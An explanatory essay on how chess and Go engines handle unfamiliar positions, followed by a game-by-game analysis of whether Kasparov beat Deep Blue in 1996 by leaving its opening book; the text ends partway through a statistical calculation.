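# How game engines handle unfamiliar positions, and whether opponents can exploit what they learned from earlier games

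## How does a game engine choose a move, and when is a position unfamiliar to it?

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. Engines have beaten the best human players at all three. Most engines draw on earlier games, through a stored list of opening moves, rules of thumb that programmers took from expert play, or a neural network, which is a large adjustable formula that is trained on millions of positions. An opponent may therefore hope to win by steering the game into positions that were rare in those earlier games. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said that he did this to IBM's Deep Blue in 1996. Testing such a claim takes some knowledge of how engines work, because "unfamiliar" can mean several things, and an engine may handle one kind of unfamiliar position well and another badly.

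### Search and evaluation

No engine can play chess by working out every game to its end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of possible continuations from the starting position at about 10^120, assuming some 30 legal moves a turn and a game of 40 moves by each side. An engine instead looks ahead a limited distance through possible moves and replies. This is its search, and the unit of depth is the ply, one move by one player. Where the search stops, an evaluation function gives the position a score without looking any further. Shannon's illustration compares a total for each side:

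score = White's total − Black's total

A side gets 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn. The king's 200 points make checkmate outweigh everything else. The side loses half a point each time a pawn has one of three weaknesses, such as being isolated (having no pawn of its own side on a neighbouring file), and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move it has. Shannon called the weights for pawn weaknesses and legal moves rough estimates. He thought every principle of chess probably had counterexamples, so the score was only a statistical guess.

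To choose a move, the engine assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself by these scores. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the score is meaningless because one side is only briefly a queen ahead. Engines therefore follow captures a little further until the position is quiet. They can still make errors when consequences lie beyond the depth of the search. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named this the horizon effect.

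The next example uses chess notation, which gives a move as the piece's letter (pawns have none) followed by the square it goes to. A square's name combines its column, or file (a to h), with its row, or rank (1 to 8, counted from White's side). An x marks a capture, and three dots after the move number mark a move by Black.

In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) describes a position of Berliner's in which a black pawn attacks a white bishop on a4. The engine searches three plies and then checks only captures. If the bishop retreats with Bb3 (ply 1), the pawn move c4 (ply 2) traps it. White has one more move (ply 3), and the capture check then finds that Black can take the bishop. If White first plays the pointless pawn move e5 (ply 1), Black takes the pawn with dxe5 (ply 2), the bishop retreats to b3 (ply 3), and the three-ply search ends. Black can still trap the bishop with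 c4, but the check skips that move because it is not a capture. The engine therefore scores the line as losing a pawn rather than a bishop, and plays e5. On White's next turn the bishop is in the same danger, and the engine gives up a rook for a lesser piece to delay the loss again.

Searching deeper removes many such errors. In another of Friedel's positions, programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns to delay the loss of a rook, which turned a won game into a draw. Today's engines find a forced checkmate there in a second or two. They search further ahead, but every search that stops before the end of the game still has a horizon.

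### Alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search

Even a few plies produce a great many positions. For decades, the standard way to reduce this work in chess was alpha-beta search, which skips lines that provably cannot affect the choice of move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives a small example. The engine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of 3 and 6. The opponent will choose the lower, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a score of 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the engine can reject it without examining the other reply. If the search tries the best moves first, it may need to examine only a thousand end positions in a tree with a million, which lets an engine look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

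The proof that B can be discarded depends on accurate scores. If the true value of A is 1 but the evaluation function gives it 3, alpha-beta search still discards B. Practical engines also make cuts based on rules of thumb. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes such cuts in Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine.

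Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on promising lines and proves nothing about the ones it neglects. The method came out of Go. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Brügmann first tried scoring Go positions by playing random games from them, and Coulom later combined that idea with a tree search. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues present, replaces the random games with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs an expected result and a probability for each move. Each pass of the search starts from the current position and works down the tree, favouring moves with a high probability, a high average result so far and few visits (earlier passes through that move). When the pass reaches a new position, the network estimates the expected result, and the search adds that estimate to the averages along the path. When time is up, the program plays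 the move with the most visits.

The two methods search at very different speeds. In 2017 AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, exceeds 500 million on the fastest hardware. The methods also differ in how evaluation errors affect them. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging scores over a large part of the tree lets a network's errors cancel out, while alpha-beta search, which always takes the best score, can let the single worst error determine the move it plays.

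Averaging, however, can hide a single strong reply. Suppose a move allows twenty replies, of which nineteen are harmless and one wins for the opponent. Alpha-beta search scores the move by the winning reply. An average starts high and falls only as the search visits that reply more often, which takes a long time if the network gives it a low probability. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that such traps, some of them only a few plies deep, are abundant even in grandmaster chess. The finding predates the networks that now guide the search, and a good network will immediately give many of the refutations a high probability, but only if it has learned them.

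### Opening books, trained networks and self-play

An opening book is a stored set of early positions with moves the engine can play without searching. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings, which the machine would follow until the opponent deviated or the line ran out. He remarked that this was hardly cheating, since masters also play the opening from memory. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) explains that many programs file the book by position rather than by sequence of moves. If an opponent only changes the order of some well-known moves, the game therefore soon returns to a position in the book.

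Once a game leaves the opening book, the engine relies on search and evaluation. A hand-written evaluation function such as Shannon's adds up weighted features of the position. A programmer can see which features lowered the score and adjust their weights, such as the weight for isolated pawns. A trained network has no separate weight for isolated pawns. It takes the placement of the pieces as numbers and passes them through many layers of weights, which training has adjusted until the output came close to known results or to the scores of a stronger program. The network can learn patterns that nobody has described, but it can also make errors that nobody designed into it. Chess engines have switched to networks, and Stockfish's developers removed its last hand-written evaluation in version 16.1.

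In self-play, a program gets its training positions from games against itself. AlphaZero began with random moves and played 44 million such games of chess. A learned program's training distribution is the range of positions it was trained on and how often each kind occurred.

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 starting arrangements and leaves the rest of the game nearly unchanged. Ordinary opening books become useless from the first move, so the variant helps separate an engine's general skill from its use of stored openings.

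### Three ways for a position to be unfamiliar

An engine is out of book when its opening book holds no move for the current position. We can't tell from this alone how well the engine will play. For example, in a middle game at move 25, White may be a rook ahead with no threats on either side. Hardly any book reaches that far, but even Shannon's formula correctly gives White a large advantage. Here, leaving the book only means that the engine uses some of its clock time to choose a move.

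An engine misjudges a position when its evaluation function scores it wrongly and its search does not look far enough ahead to correct the error. This can happen even in positions covered by its opening book. In the Marshall Attack, a much-studied opening line, Black gives up a pawn for lasting pressure against White's king. Books follow the line for many moves, and strong players consider the pressure worth the pawn, but a formula that mostly counts material puts Black about a pawn behind. This error can affect the engine's play only once it leaves its book and has to choose its own moves. So when an engine goes wrong soon after leaving its book, the surprise move may only have exposed a weakness that was already there.

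Only learned programs can face out-of-distribution positions, which are of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. The network still scores such a position but gives no warning that it is unfamiliar, and the accuracy of the score depends on how well the patterns it learned carry over. Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, gives a rough measure of the effect. When Stockfish's developers added Chess960 positions to the training data for version 15.1, the engine improved most in that game, by up to 50 Elo rating points when each side had its own shuffled arrangement. A 50-point lead means scoring about 57 percent. Some of the gain may have come from the release's new network design, but the size of the gain suggests that the engine had been playing these positions only somewhat below its best.

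A network can also misjudge positions it regularly encounters. From version 16.1, Stockfish used a small second network to score easily decided positions quickly. Version 19 dropped it, and play improved in positions where the small network had done poorly, which were positions the developers had routinely used it to score.

These conditions can also occur together. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a Go program modelled on AlphaZero, then trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program kept playing stones until the board was almost full. The first program then passed, which ended the game, and it lost even though its network had rated the pass a certain win. The researchers' best guess is that boards like this had appeared in self-play only at the very start of training. More search did not reliably help. In one case it lowered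 the estimate for passing to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win, but the search had by then visited that move so many times that the program chose it anyway. A large caveat is that the game used a computer scoring rule that counts hopeless stones still on the board. Human players would have removed them and given the first program the win.

### Exploitability

A player's exploitability is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Write v* for the result that perfect play guarantees, and v(π, b) for the result that player π gets against that best-suited opponent b. Then

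exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b)

The table below gives invented average scores over many games, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Perfect play in this game guarantees a draw, so v* is 0.50. No opponent outside the table does better against these players than the opponents listed in it.

| Player | Against a novice | Against a master | Against a rival engine | Against a specialist | Worst result | Exploitability |
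|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engine | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Careful player | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Player who always resigns | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In a tournament without the specialist, the strong engine averages 0.92 and the careful player averages 0.67, so the results give no sign that the strong engine loses to the specialist every time. The specialist may play poorly against everyone else, since it needs only one line of play that the strong engine always answers wrongly. Shannon foresaw the simplest version of this weakness, in which a machine always makes the same move in the same position, so anyone who has beaten it once can win again by repeating the same moves. He suggested having the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value.

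By this measure, the strong engine is no better than the player who always resigns, so the measure misses an obvious difference between them. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess, and propose also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. Exact exploitability can't be computed for a game as large as Go, which has around 10^170 decision points, but training an opponent against a fixed copy of the program gives a lower bound. In their Go experiment, the trained opponent always found a way to win, but took considerably longer when the program searched more before each move. In chess, the trained opponent beat a copy taken early in the program's training and failed against later ones. They suspect it failed because it never won a game it could start learning from, so the result doesn't show whether the later copies had a weakness.

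## What did Deep Blue take from earlier games?

IBM built Deep Blue in the mid-1990s to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in February 1996, and a revised version of the machine won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Kasparov could lead Deep Blue out of its opening book or into positions that its evaluation function scored wrongly, but not out of a training distribution, because it had no neural network. How much he could gain by leaving the book depended on what the machine had stored from earlier games and how it chose moves when it had nothing stored for a position.

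### Search and evaluation

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) is the builders' account of both versions of the machine. The 1996 version was an IBM supercomputer with 36 nodes (separate computers on a fast network) and 216 chess chips. Each chip could generate moves, score positions and search a few plies by itself, at 1.6 to 2 million positions a second. The whole machine searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, well below the chips' combined maximum, because it is hard to keep so many chips usefully busy on one search. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* (Popyack, 1996), an eyewitness report on the first game, repeats an IBM figure of 256 chips, but the builders' count is 216.

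Deep Blue's search started from the position on the board and needed no record of how anyone had played it before. Hsu (1999) explains that in a 12-ply search by the 1997 version, one node searched the first four plies and all the nodes together searched the next four. The chips then searched the last four and scored the positions they reached. The builders left the code that divided up this work largely unchanged between the matches.

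Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 6,400 features in 1996 and over 8,000 in 1997. Campbell and colleagues also call these features "patterns". Each pattern was a condition that the chip could check on any board, such as a particular piece standing on a particular square, rather than a position stored from an old game. Each had a value, and a position's score was essentially the sum of the values of the patterns present. Shannon's 1950 formula worked the same way with a handful of terms.

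The builders explain one group of features in detail, the 1997 version's table for rooks on files. For each file, the chip looked up a value for each side using five facts:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file
- what blocked the rook's path or protected that pawn (four cases)
- whether the side had a pawn of its own on the file
- how many of its rooks were not stuck behind its own pawns (none, one or two)
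- how close the file was to the centre (four classes)

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations for each side. Each entry held a basic value for the formation and two settings for how much it added to an attack on the enemy king. The chip reduced the king-attack part as pieces left the board, because an exposed king matters less in an endgame.

Suppose White has a rook on the d-file, the file has no pawns, and the rook can safely reach the seventh or eighth rank. The chip finds the same entry whether the position has occurred in a thousand grandmaster games or in none. The score could therefore be accurate for a new position and poor for a very common one whose most important feature was missing from the chip or had the wrong value.

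Past experience influenced which features the chip had. The 1997 version, for example, penalized some common ways a knight can get trapped. If a knight was trapped in an unusual way, those penalties would not apply, and the search would have to discover that the knight was lost. The builders could change the features' values in software, but they could not add features to a finished chip, so they had to do without a missing feature or approximate it with existing ones. Hsu acknowledges that the 1996 machine had serious gaps in its chess knowledge, though far fewer than Cray Blitz, a program that lost all four games of a 1984 match to the chess master David Levy.

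### Who set the values?

People set most of the values in Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand. Campbell and colleagues report two exceptions, both from the preparations for the 1997 match. One automated tool searched for features that people needed to examine more closely, and another showed that the values for pawns sheltering the king were too low.

The idea that Deep Blue got its judgement from old games may go back to Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same people. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how the team tuned Deep Thought's evaluation function, which had about 120 adjustable values, on 900 master games. They assumed that the position after a grandmaster's move was probably better than the positions after the other legal moves. Their program then adjusted all the values together so that the function's scores agreed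 with the grandmasters' choices as closely as possible.

Even Deep Thought, then, kept only about 120 numbers from the games and stored none of their positions. A grandmaster's preference for active rooks, for instance, could raise the value of an open file, and that new value applied to every later position with one. The builders judged the resulting evaluation function to be about as good as the hand-tuned functions of the leading academic programs, but worse than those of the best commercial ones.

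### The order of decision

Deep Blue did keep specific information about earlier games, but in a separate part of the system that dealt with the opening. Before each move it went through these steps:

1. If the opening book held a move for the position, Deep Blue played it immediately.
2. If not, Deep Blue looked for the position in its extended book, a table of bonuses and penalties for moves that grandmasters had played. When one move had a very large bonus and the others had much smaller ones, it could play that move without searching.
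3. In other positions from the extended book, it searched as usual but adjusted the scores of the moves by their bonuses and penalties.
4. If the position was in neither book, it searched without any adjustment.

Deep Blue's 1997 opening book was small, with about 4,000 positions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin created most of it with help from three other grandmasters, and Deep Blue checked every position in overnight runs. The team chose openings that led to positions the machine played well, which were often tactically complicated.

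Hsu told Popyack that the team also added Deep Blue's own games against Kasparov to its opening database, so that it would eventually stop repeating the moves of a game it had lost. This partly addressed the danger of repeated losses that Shannon had foreseen. The hardware made exact repetition less likely too. When two moves had equal scores, Deep Blue played the one it found first, and its many processors did not always finish in the same order.

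Deep Blue also had endgame databases, which covered every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns, and some with six. They recorded whether a side was in a lost position. These results came from exhaustive calculation, not from games people had played. The databases had little influence on either match.

### How the extended book worked

The extended book, which the builders introduced in 1991, summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. It covered several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves of those games, too many to enter by hand. It could largely replace the opening book, as it did when a configuration error left Deep Blue without one in game 2 of the 1996 match.

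For each position, a formula gave a value to every move that the games contained. Campbell and colleagues list what went into it:

- how often grandmasters had played the move
- how often they had played it compared with the alternatives
- how strong those players were
- how recently they had played it
- how well the move had done in those games
- whether commentators had marked it as strong or weak
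- whether someone had actually played it or a commentator had only suggested it, which counted for less

A recent move could sometimes outweigh a much more popular old one. This is sensible because players who choose a new move usually know the older games. If someone finds a strong reply to a popular line, grandmasters may abandon the line within months, even though it still leads in total games played. The builders describe their formula as ad hoc and do not publish it, but they do say that a bonus could be as high as half a pawn.

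In the paper's example, the move d4 has a 10-point bonus in the starting position. Deep Blue would then prefer d4 as long as d4's search score was no more than 10 points below that of the best other move. If the best other move scored 40, d4 would need only 30. Deep Blue applied the bonus during the alpha-beta search. The table below uses invented search scores and assumes that the other moves have no bonus.

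| Search score of d4 | Score with the bonus | Best other move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 44 | 40 | d4 |
| 31 | 41 | 40 | d4 |
| 29 | 39 | 40 | the other move |
| −260 | −250 | 40 | the other move |

Deep Blue would have rejected d4 in all four cases without the bonus. The bonus changes the decision only in the first two, where the scores are close. In the last case, the search has found that d4 loses a piece, so even the largest possible bonus of 50 points would not change the decision. If the other move also had a bonus of 6 points, only the 4-point difference between the bonuses would count.

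Deep Blue could not catch errors in the moves it played without searching. If the grandmasters had all overlooked a strong reply, the machine could repeat their mistake. An opponent who wanted to exploit its stored games would therefore have had more to gain by preparing such a reply and staying in the books than by leaving them.

The extended book also covered only the exact positions it listed, so moving one pawn by one square could produce a position with no entry, even if the same plans worked in both. The evaluation function would still score the two positions using much the same features.

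### From book moves to search in game 2 of 1997

Game 2 of the rematch, in which Deep Blue had White, went through every step of this procedure. According to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*, Kasparov decided just before the game to play an unusual line that would not be in the machine's opening database. The moves below are from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

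| Deep Blue's moves | Source of the move | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 to 9.h3 | Opening book | No |
| 10.d4 to 17.Be3 | Extended book, played automatically | No |
| 18.Qd2 | Search, with a 17-point bonus | Yes |
| 19.a4 | Search, with a 9-point bonus | Yes |
| 20.Nxh4 onwards | Search alone | Yes |

Kasparov's ninth move, a quiet pawn move to h6, took Deep Blue out of its opening book, but grandmasters had played the position often enough for the extended book to supply the next eight moves automatically. Without the extended book, Kasparov's plan would have worked. After those eight moves, the extended book's influence shrank to 17 hundredths of a pawn and then to 9 hundredths. On move 19 Kasparov moved his knight to h4, which none of the stored games contained, and from then on Deep Blue had no help from either book. It already had a comfortable position, and it won the game.

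### What did Deep Blue lose outside both books?

Deep Blue saved clock time in game 2 by playing its first 17 moves without searching. The rules gave each player two hours for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move. Deep Blue had nearly the full two hours for the other 23, or about 5.2 minutes each, which is 1.7 times as long. Hsu and colleagues estimated in 1990 that each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about six when a program uses alpha-beta search. At that rate, the extra time would let Deep Blue search about a third of a ply beyond its usual 12 or so. The real gain was probably smaller, because Deep Blue kept a considerable amount of time in reserve.

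Once a game left the openings that grandmasters knew, Deep Blue also lost the bonuses for moves that had worked well in grandmaster games. When several opening moves had nearly equal search scores, a small bonus could steer it towards the one that had worked best in practice. The bonuses could matter more than their size suggests, because the results of grandmaster games reflect consequences that appear 20 or 30 moves later, far beyond what the search could reach. Kasparov had no such record to consult in these positions either.

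The team had filled Deep Blue's opening book with openings that suited the machine, so an opponent who left the book early had a better chance of reaching positions that the evaluation function scored inaccurately.

When a position was in neither book, Deep Blue still searched and evaluated as usual. Popyack saw this happen in the first game of the 1996 match, when Kasparov's tenth move took Deep Blue out of its book. Play slowed as Deep Blue began to search, and it won the game.

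## Did Kasparov win in 1996 by leaving familiar openings?

After losing the first game of the 1996 match, Kasparov won games 2, 5 and 6 and drew games 3 and 4. He then wrote an essay for *TIME* that gave two easily confused explanations for his win.

Kasparov gives two explanations for his win. At one point, he writes, he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue could not compare the new position meaningfully with similar ones in its database, so it had to start calculating and found no good plan. A human would have judged the change meaningless and moved on. His second explanation is that throughout the last five games he tried to give Deep Blue no concrete goal to calculate towards. If it could find no way to win material, attack the king or satisfy another of its programmed priorities, it drifted and got into trouble.

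These can be called the move-order claim, which is about positions outside the machine's opening book, and the no-target claim, which is about positions the machine misjudged. A game can leave known openings on move 5 and become a tactical fight, or follow them to move 20 and reach a position with nothing to attack. If the move-order claim is right, Deep Blue should have gone wrong soon after the known moves ran out. If the no-target claim is right, it should have gone wrong in quiet positions whenever they arose, and played well in open ones even without a book.

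Deep Blue's extended book was a table of bonuses for grandmaster moves. Kasparov was right that it did not draw on similar positions, though it could help again if a different move order led back to a position in the table. It is unclear whether Deep Blue played worse when a position was not in the table. Kasparov does not name the game he had in mind, so the fairest test uses all six games.

### Where did the known moves end?

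The table gives approximate answers, based mostly on what commentators wrote at the time.

| Game | Kasparov's colour | Known moves ended | Who stood better then | Turning point | Kasparov's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Move 10 | Disputed | Moves 23–25 | Loss |
| 2 | White | About move 13 | Kasparov, slightly | Move 48 | Win |
| 3 | Black | Unclear | Kasparov, slightly, by move 18 | None | Draw |
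| 4 | White | Unclear | Kasparov, slightly | None | Draw |
| 5 | Black | About move 12 | Roughly level | Moves 24–31 | Win |
| 6 | White | About move 5 | Roughly level | Moves 28–30 | Win |

Game 1 counts most against the move-order claim, because the unfamiliar position gave Kasparov more trouble than it gave Deep Blue. Kasparov took Deep Blue out of its book on move 10 by putting a bishop on b4. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Polhill (1996) guessed that Kasparov chose the move for this purpose, and thought it did more harm than good. Three moves later, Deep Blue put a knight on b5. Polhill called this superb, because a human would have assumed that Black could soon chase the knight away with a pawn. Kasparov then thought for 27 minutes, the longest pause of the game according to Popyack, who was in the room.

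Deep Blue also had time for the extra calculation. Popyack noted that after 24 moves each, it had 75 minutes left for the 16 moves before the time control, and Kasparov had 41.

The turning point came on move 23, when Deep Blue let Kasparov take a pawn. Kasparov had believed that no computer would make such a sacrifice, since the compensation seemed to lie in the long-term weakness of Black's pawns and king. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. Its queen took a pawn on b6 six plies after the sacrifice. Kasparov tried to counterattack against the white king, but Deep Blue defended accurately and won, despite being out of book. Chabris reports in *The Last Human Champion?* that many commentators blamed Kasparov's poor defence, while Kasparov himself called the machine's play flawless.

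Game 2 came closer to an experiment, though an accidental one, because a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book for the whole game. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, notes that the problem became apparent on move 2, when the machine spent time on a reply that should have been almost instant. The extended book still guided it along known theory until about move 13.

Keene (1996) writes in *Pythonesque* that in 1988 grandmasters had analyzed the position after Black's twelfth move and judged it adequate for Black. Kasparov's next move, Qf3, showed that White kept a slight edge. Black usually begins a game slightly worse anyway, so the missing opening book had done little visible damage.

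The game then lasted another 60 moves. Newborn collects assessments by Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, that show how long the result stayed open. Seirawan thought Kasparov had an easy win at move 23 but a problematic one by move 29. An exchange of rooks on move 32 then removed most of Kasparov's winning chances. Seirawan placed Deep Blue's last mistake at move 48, about 35 moves after opening theory ended.

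In game 5, Kasparov chose the Petroff Defence, which he had tried only twice before in serious games, according to Chabris. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who prepared Deep Blue's openings, had anticipated this choice, and Deep Blue steered the game into a different opening with open lines. The Internet Chess Club's *DEEPBLUE5* (1996), a log of live commentary, records that another chess program, Crafty, ran out of stored opening moves after Kasparov's twelfth move. Crafty then searched for more than five minutes and put Deep Blue about a third of a pawn ahead. The human commentators judged the position equal or slightly better for Deep Blue. Deep Blue's serious trouble began twelve moves later.

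Game 3 adds little evidence on this question. The first six moves repeated game 1, and Kasparov again put a bishop on b4. Newborn cites Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's view that Kasparov had a slightly better position by move 18. Deep Blue defended and drew on move 39.

### The rare fourth move in games 4 and 6

Games 4 and 6 better support the move-order claim. Both began 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 c6 3.c4 e6 4.Nbd2. The last move brings the knight (N) on the b-file to d2, whereas most players would put it on c3 or make a different move. In the Internet Chess Club's log of game 6, *DEEPBLUE6* (1996), the international master Schroer remarked that the move was quite rare and "seems like a good way to get out of DB's big opening book".

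Kasparov's 4.Nbd2 may not have taken Deep Blue out of its opening book. Crafty's book contained the move with a share of 8 percent, along with Black's main reply, two White moves after that and two further replies for Black. If Crafty's book went this far, Deep Blue's extended book very probably did too.

The move also has an ordinary chess purpose. Schroer described it as a weapon against the Meran, a heavily analysed defence in which Black takes White's pawn on c4 and then advances the b-pawn, often to attack a knight on c3. A knight on d2 avoids this attack and can recapture on c4, so Kasparov could sensibly have played the move against a human.

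In game 4, Deep Blue played the reply that Crafty's book favoured. Newborn quotes a judgement that Kasparov came out of the opening slightly better, but the advantage disappeared and he was glad to escape with a draw. Kasparov said afterwards that he had spent too much time on the opening and was short of time later, so unusual openings can use up a human's time as well as a machine's.

In game 6, Deep Blue played a different fifth move, c5. Its c-pawn had already moved one square, so it took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one. The move was not in Crafty's opening book, but Schroer thought it was known theory. If he was right, Deep Blue lost a move by following theory. Otherwise, the lost move is the best evidence in the match for the move-order claim, because Deep Blue wasted time as soon as it had to calculate its own move.

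The lost move did little damage at first, though. After Black's eighth move, Crafty searched for about two minutes and scored the position as equal to within a few hundredths of a pawn. This suggests that White had no quick way to punish the lost move, but it doesn't prove that Black was fine, because Crafty could misjudge quiet positions too.

### Quiet positions

A lack of targets could matter because of how Deep Blue searched. Campbell and colleagues designed it to look further along forcing lines, in which one side makes a threat and the other has few good answers, at the expense of about two plies of ordinary depth. The extra depth could uncover a checkmate or the win of a piece in a sharp position, but a quiet position had few forcing lines to extend, and the scores of reasonable moves might differ by only a few hundredths of a pawn. The choice then depended on the values of small positional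 features. If one of those values was wrong, Deep Blue could choose a move that achieved nothing and then undo it.

Game 2 illustrates the difference between fast and slow danger. On move 18, Deep Blue declined a pawn on b2. Taking it would have let Kasparov exchange rooks, break up the pawns around Deep Blue's king and bring in his queen, in a short series of forcing moves. One move later, Deep Blue took a pawn on b4. According to Keene, Kasparov's attack was now less forcing, so the machine calculated that it could survive. Kasparov did get an attack, and although Deep Blue gave the pawn back, its king never became safe.

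Much later in that game, Kasparov moved his queen seven times in a row, from move 42 to move 48. He wanted to line up his queen and bishop against the f7 pawn and take it without allowing an exchange of queens. He took it on move 49, fourteen plies after the manoeuvre began. Keene compares this kind of play to a python's, and thinks Kasparov had to suppress his normal liking for open, attacking games to win.

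The drift is easiest to see in game 5. Kasparov offered a draw on move 23. He had about 20 minutes left for 17 moves, and said afterwards that trying to win would have been risky. Deep Blue evaluated its own position as about three tenths of a pawn behind. Chabris writes that the team declined because it wanted to learn more about the machine. In Newborn's account, the team debated for so long that Deep Blue played its next move, which declined the offer.

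Over the next four moves, Deep Blue moved its queen to c3, then e3, then back to c3, while Kasparov advanced on the side of the board where the kings stood. He had four pawns there against three, so he could hope to push one through to the far end. One got there on move 34, about 20 plies after Deep Blue began moving its queen back and forth. By move 36, Kasparov was a bishop ahead but two pawns behind. In his lecture *Highlights from the Kasparov vs. Deep Blue Match*, the university chess coach Epshteyn attributes the loss to the machine's failure to recognise the danger of this pawn majority.

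### How Kasparov shut in two pieces in game 6

In game 6, Kasparov kept the position closed and let Deep Blue waste time. Between moves 11 and 19, one of Deep Blue's knights took four moves to get from f6 to the diagonally adjacent square e7, going through h5, f4 and g6. Hartston (1996), in *Even a billion moves a second*, blames an ill-advised excursion in the opening for the loss of precious time, and he probably meant these knight moves.

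On move 20, Kasparov could have captured a pawn on h7 with his bishop. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich thought that this would have given him a strong attack, but it would also have opened the position. He pushed his a-pawn instead. The rest of the plan went as follows:

1. On moves 20 and 21, White's a-pawn and b-pawn chased Black's bishop from b4 to a5 and then to c7.
2. White's c-pawn advanced to c5 on move 22 and his b-pawn to b5 on move 26, which left Black's pieces less room.
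3. On move 28, Deep Blue moved a rook from c8 into the corner at a8.
4. White's a-pawn reached a5 on move 29. Deep Blue replied by moving its own a-pawn to a6.
5. On move 30, White pushed his b-pawn to b6 and attacked the bishop, which retreated to b8.

The bishop could now move only to a7 or c7, and White's pawn on b6 attacked both squares. The rook next to it could move only to a7, where the same pawn could take it, and neither piece moved again. Seirawan called the bishop's retreat a losing move, and by move 32 he considered the game over. Kasparov was free to attack elsewhere with all his pieces. Deep Blue's team resigned after his 43rd move, although the computer was still a pawn ahead.

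The horizon effect can explain the early part of this. When the bishop went to c7 on move 21, White's b6 was still 17 plies away, and even the faster 1997 version of Deep Blue usually searched about 12 plies ahead in positions without forcing moves.

The last steps need another explanation. When Deep Blue moved its rook into the corner, b6 was only three plies away, and when it pushed its pawn to a6, White could lock the position on the next move. The bishop could have retreated to d8 instead, leaving the rook a way out along the back rank. The search must have reached these positions. Either the evaluation function did not penalise the shut-in pieces enough, or all the alternatives scored even worse.

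According to Epshteyn's lecture, Deep Blue's programmers had never properly adjusted a parameter that signals when bishops are trapped, which supports the idea that the penalty was too small. Chabris, however, doubted that anyone could trace the loss to a single missing piece of chess knowledge. A poorly set parameter could explain the moves around move 30, but not why Deep Blue spent the previous ten moves retreating.

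### Did Kasparov really avoid giving the machine targets?

Kasparov's description fits games 2 and 6 much better than the last five games as a whole. Commentators on the Internet Chess Club agreed that the opening of game 5 was too open to be an anti-computer opening. Schroer added that wide-open positions ought to favour the machine, and that Kasparov had been playing into them all match. Kasparov's draw offer also suggests that he did not expect Deep Blue to collapse once the position became quiet.

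Deep Blue did not always lose when it played without a plan. In game 4, Kasparov got an advantage that he called serious but hard to turn into anything concrete. Newborn thinks Deep Blue had no useful plan by move 29, when it made a king move that achieved nothing. Yet by move 35 it had stopped Kasparov's attack and created its own chances. Kasparov was short of time and eventually gave up a rook for a knight and a pawn to reach a position he could hold. Positions that left Deep Blue without targets helped Kasparov only when he also had a plan and enough time to carry it out.

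Kasparov had good reason to think that the machine's strength depended on the position. After game 3, he estimated that its level varied from move to move between about 2300, the rating of a strong amateur, and 3000, well above any human of the time. Newborn also suggests that Kasparov had learned something about Deep Blue's priorities from game 1, where it twice made exchanges that damaged Black's pawns.

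### Which claim survives?

The move-order claim describes the machine accurately, but the six games offer little evidence that leaving the books decided the match. Deep Blue won the game in which Kasparov took it out of book on move 10, and it reached a playable position in the game for which it had no opening book. In its three losses, the decisive errors came at least a dozen moves after the known moves ended.

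A narrower version of the no-target claim still holds. Kasparov won when danger built up too slowly for Deep Blue's search to find it, or took a form that its evaluation function underrated. These positions did not have to be unfamiliar. Extra pawns on one side of the board and bishops stuck behind pawns are standard subjects in chess books and occur in many grandmaster games, but Deep Blue's database of such games influenced only its choice of opening moves.

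The builders reached a similar diagnosis. Campbell and colleagues added features to the evaluation function to address specific problems in the 1996 games. They considered the search good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on evaluation. They substantially changed how the program scored the pieces' freedom to move and the king's safety, among other features. Their changes show what they believed had gone wrong, and they knew the machine better than anyone, but they did not publish a test comparing how the old and new versions played these positions.

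### How much can six games show?

Kasparov scored 4 points out of 6, or 67 percent. In a long series of games, Newborn's rating table would translate this into an advantage of about 125 points. Newborn himself warns that six games are too few for a firm conclusion, and a short calculation shows why. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the six results have a standard deviation of about 0.41. The standard error of the average, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is

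0.41 / √6 ≈ 0.17

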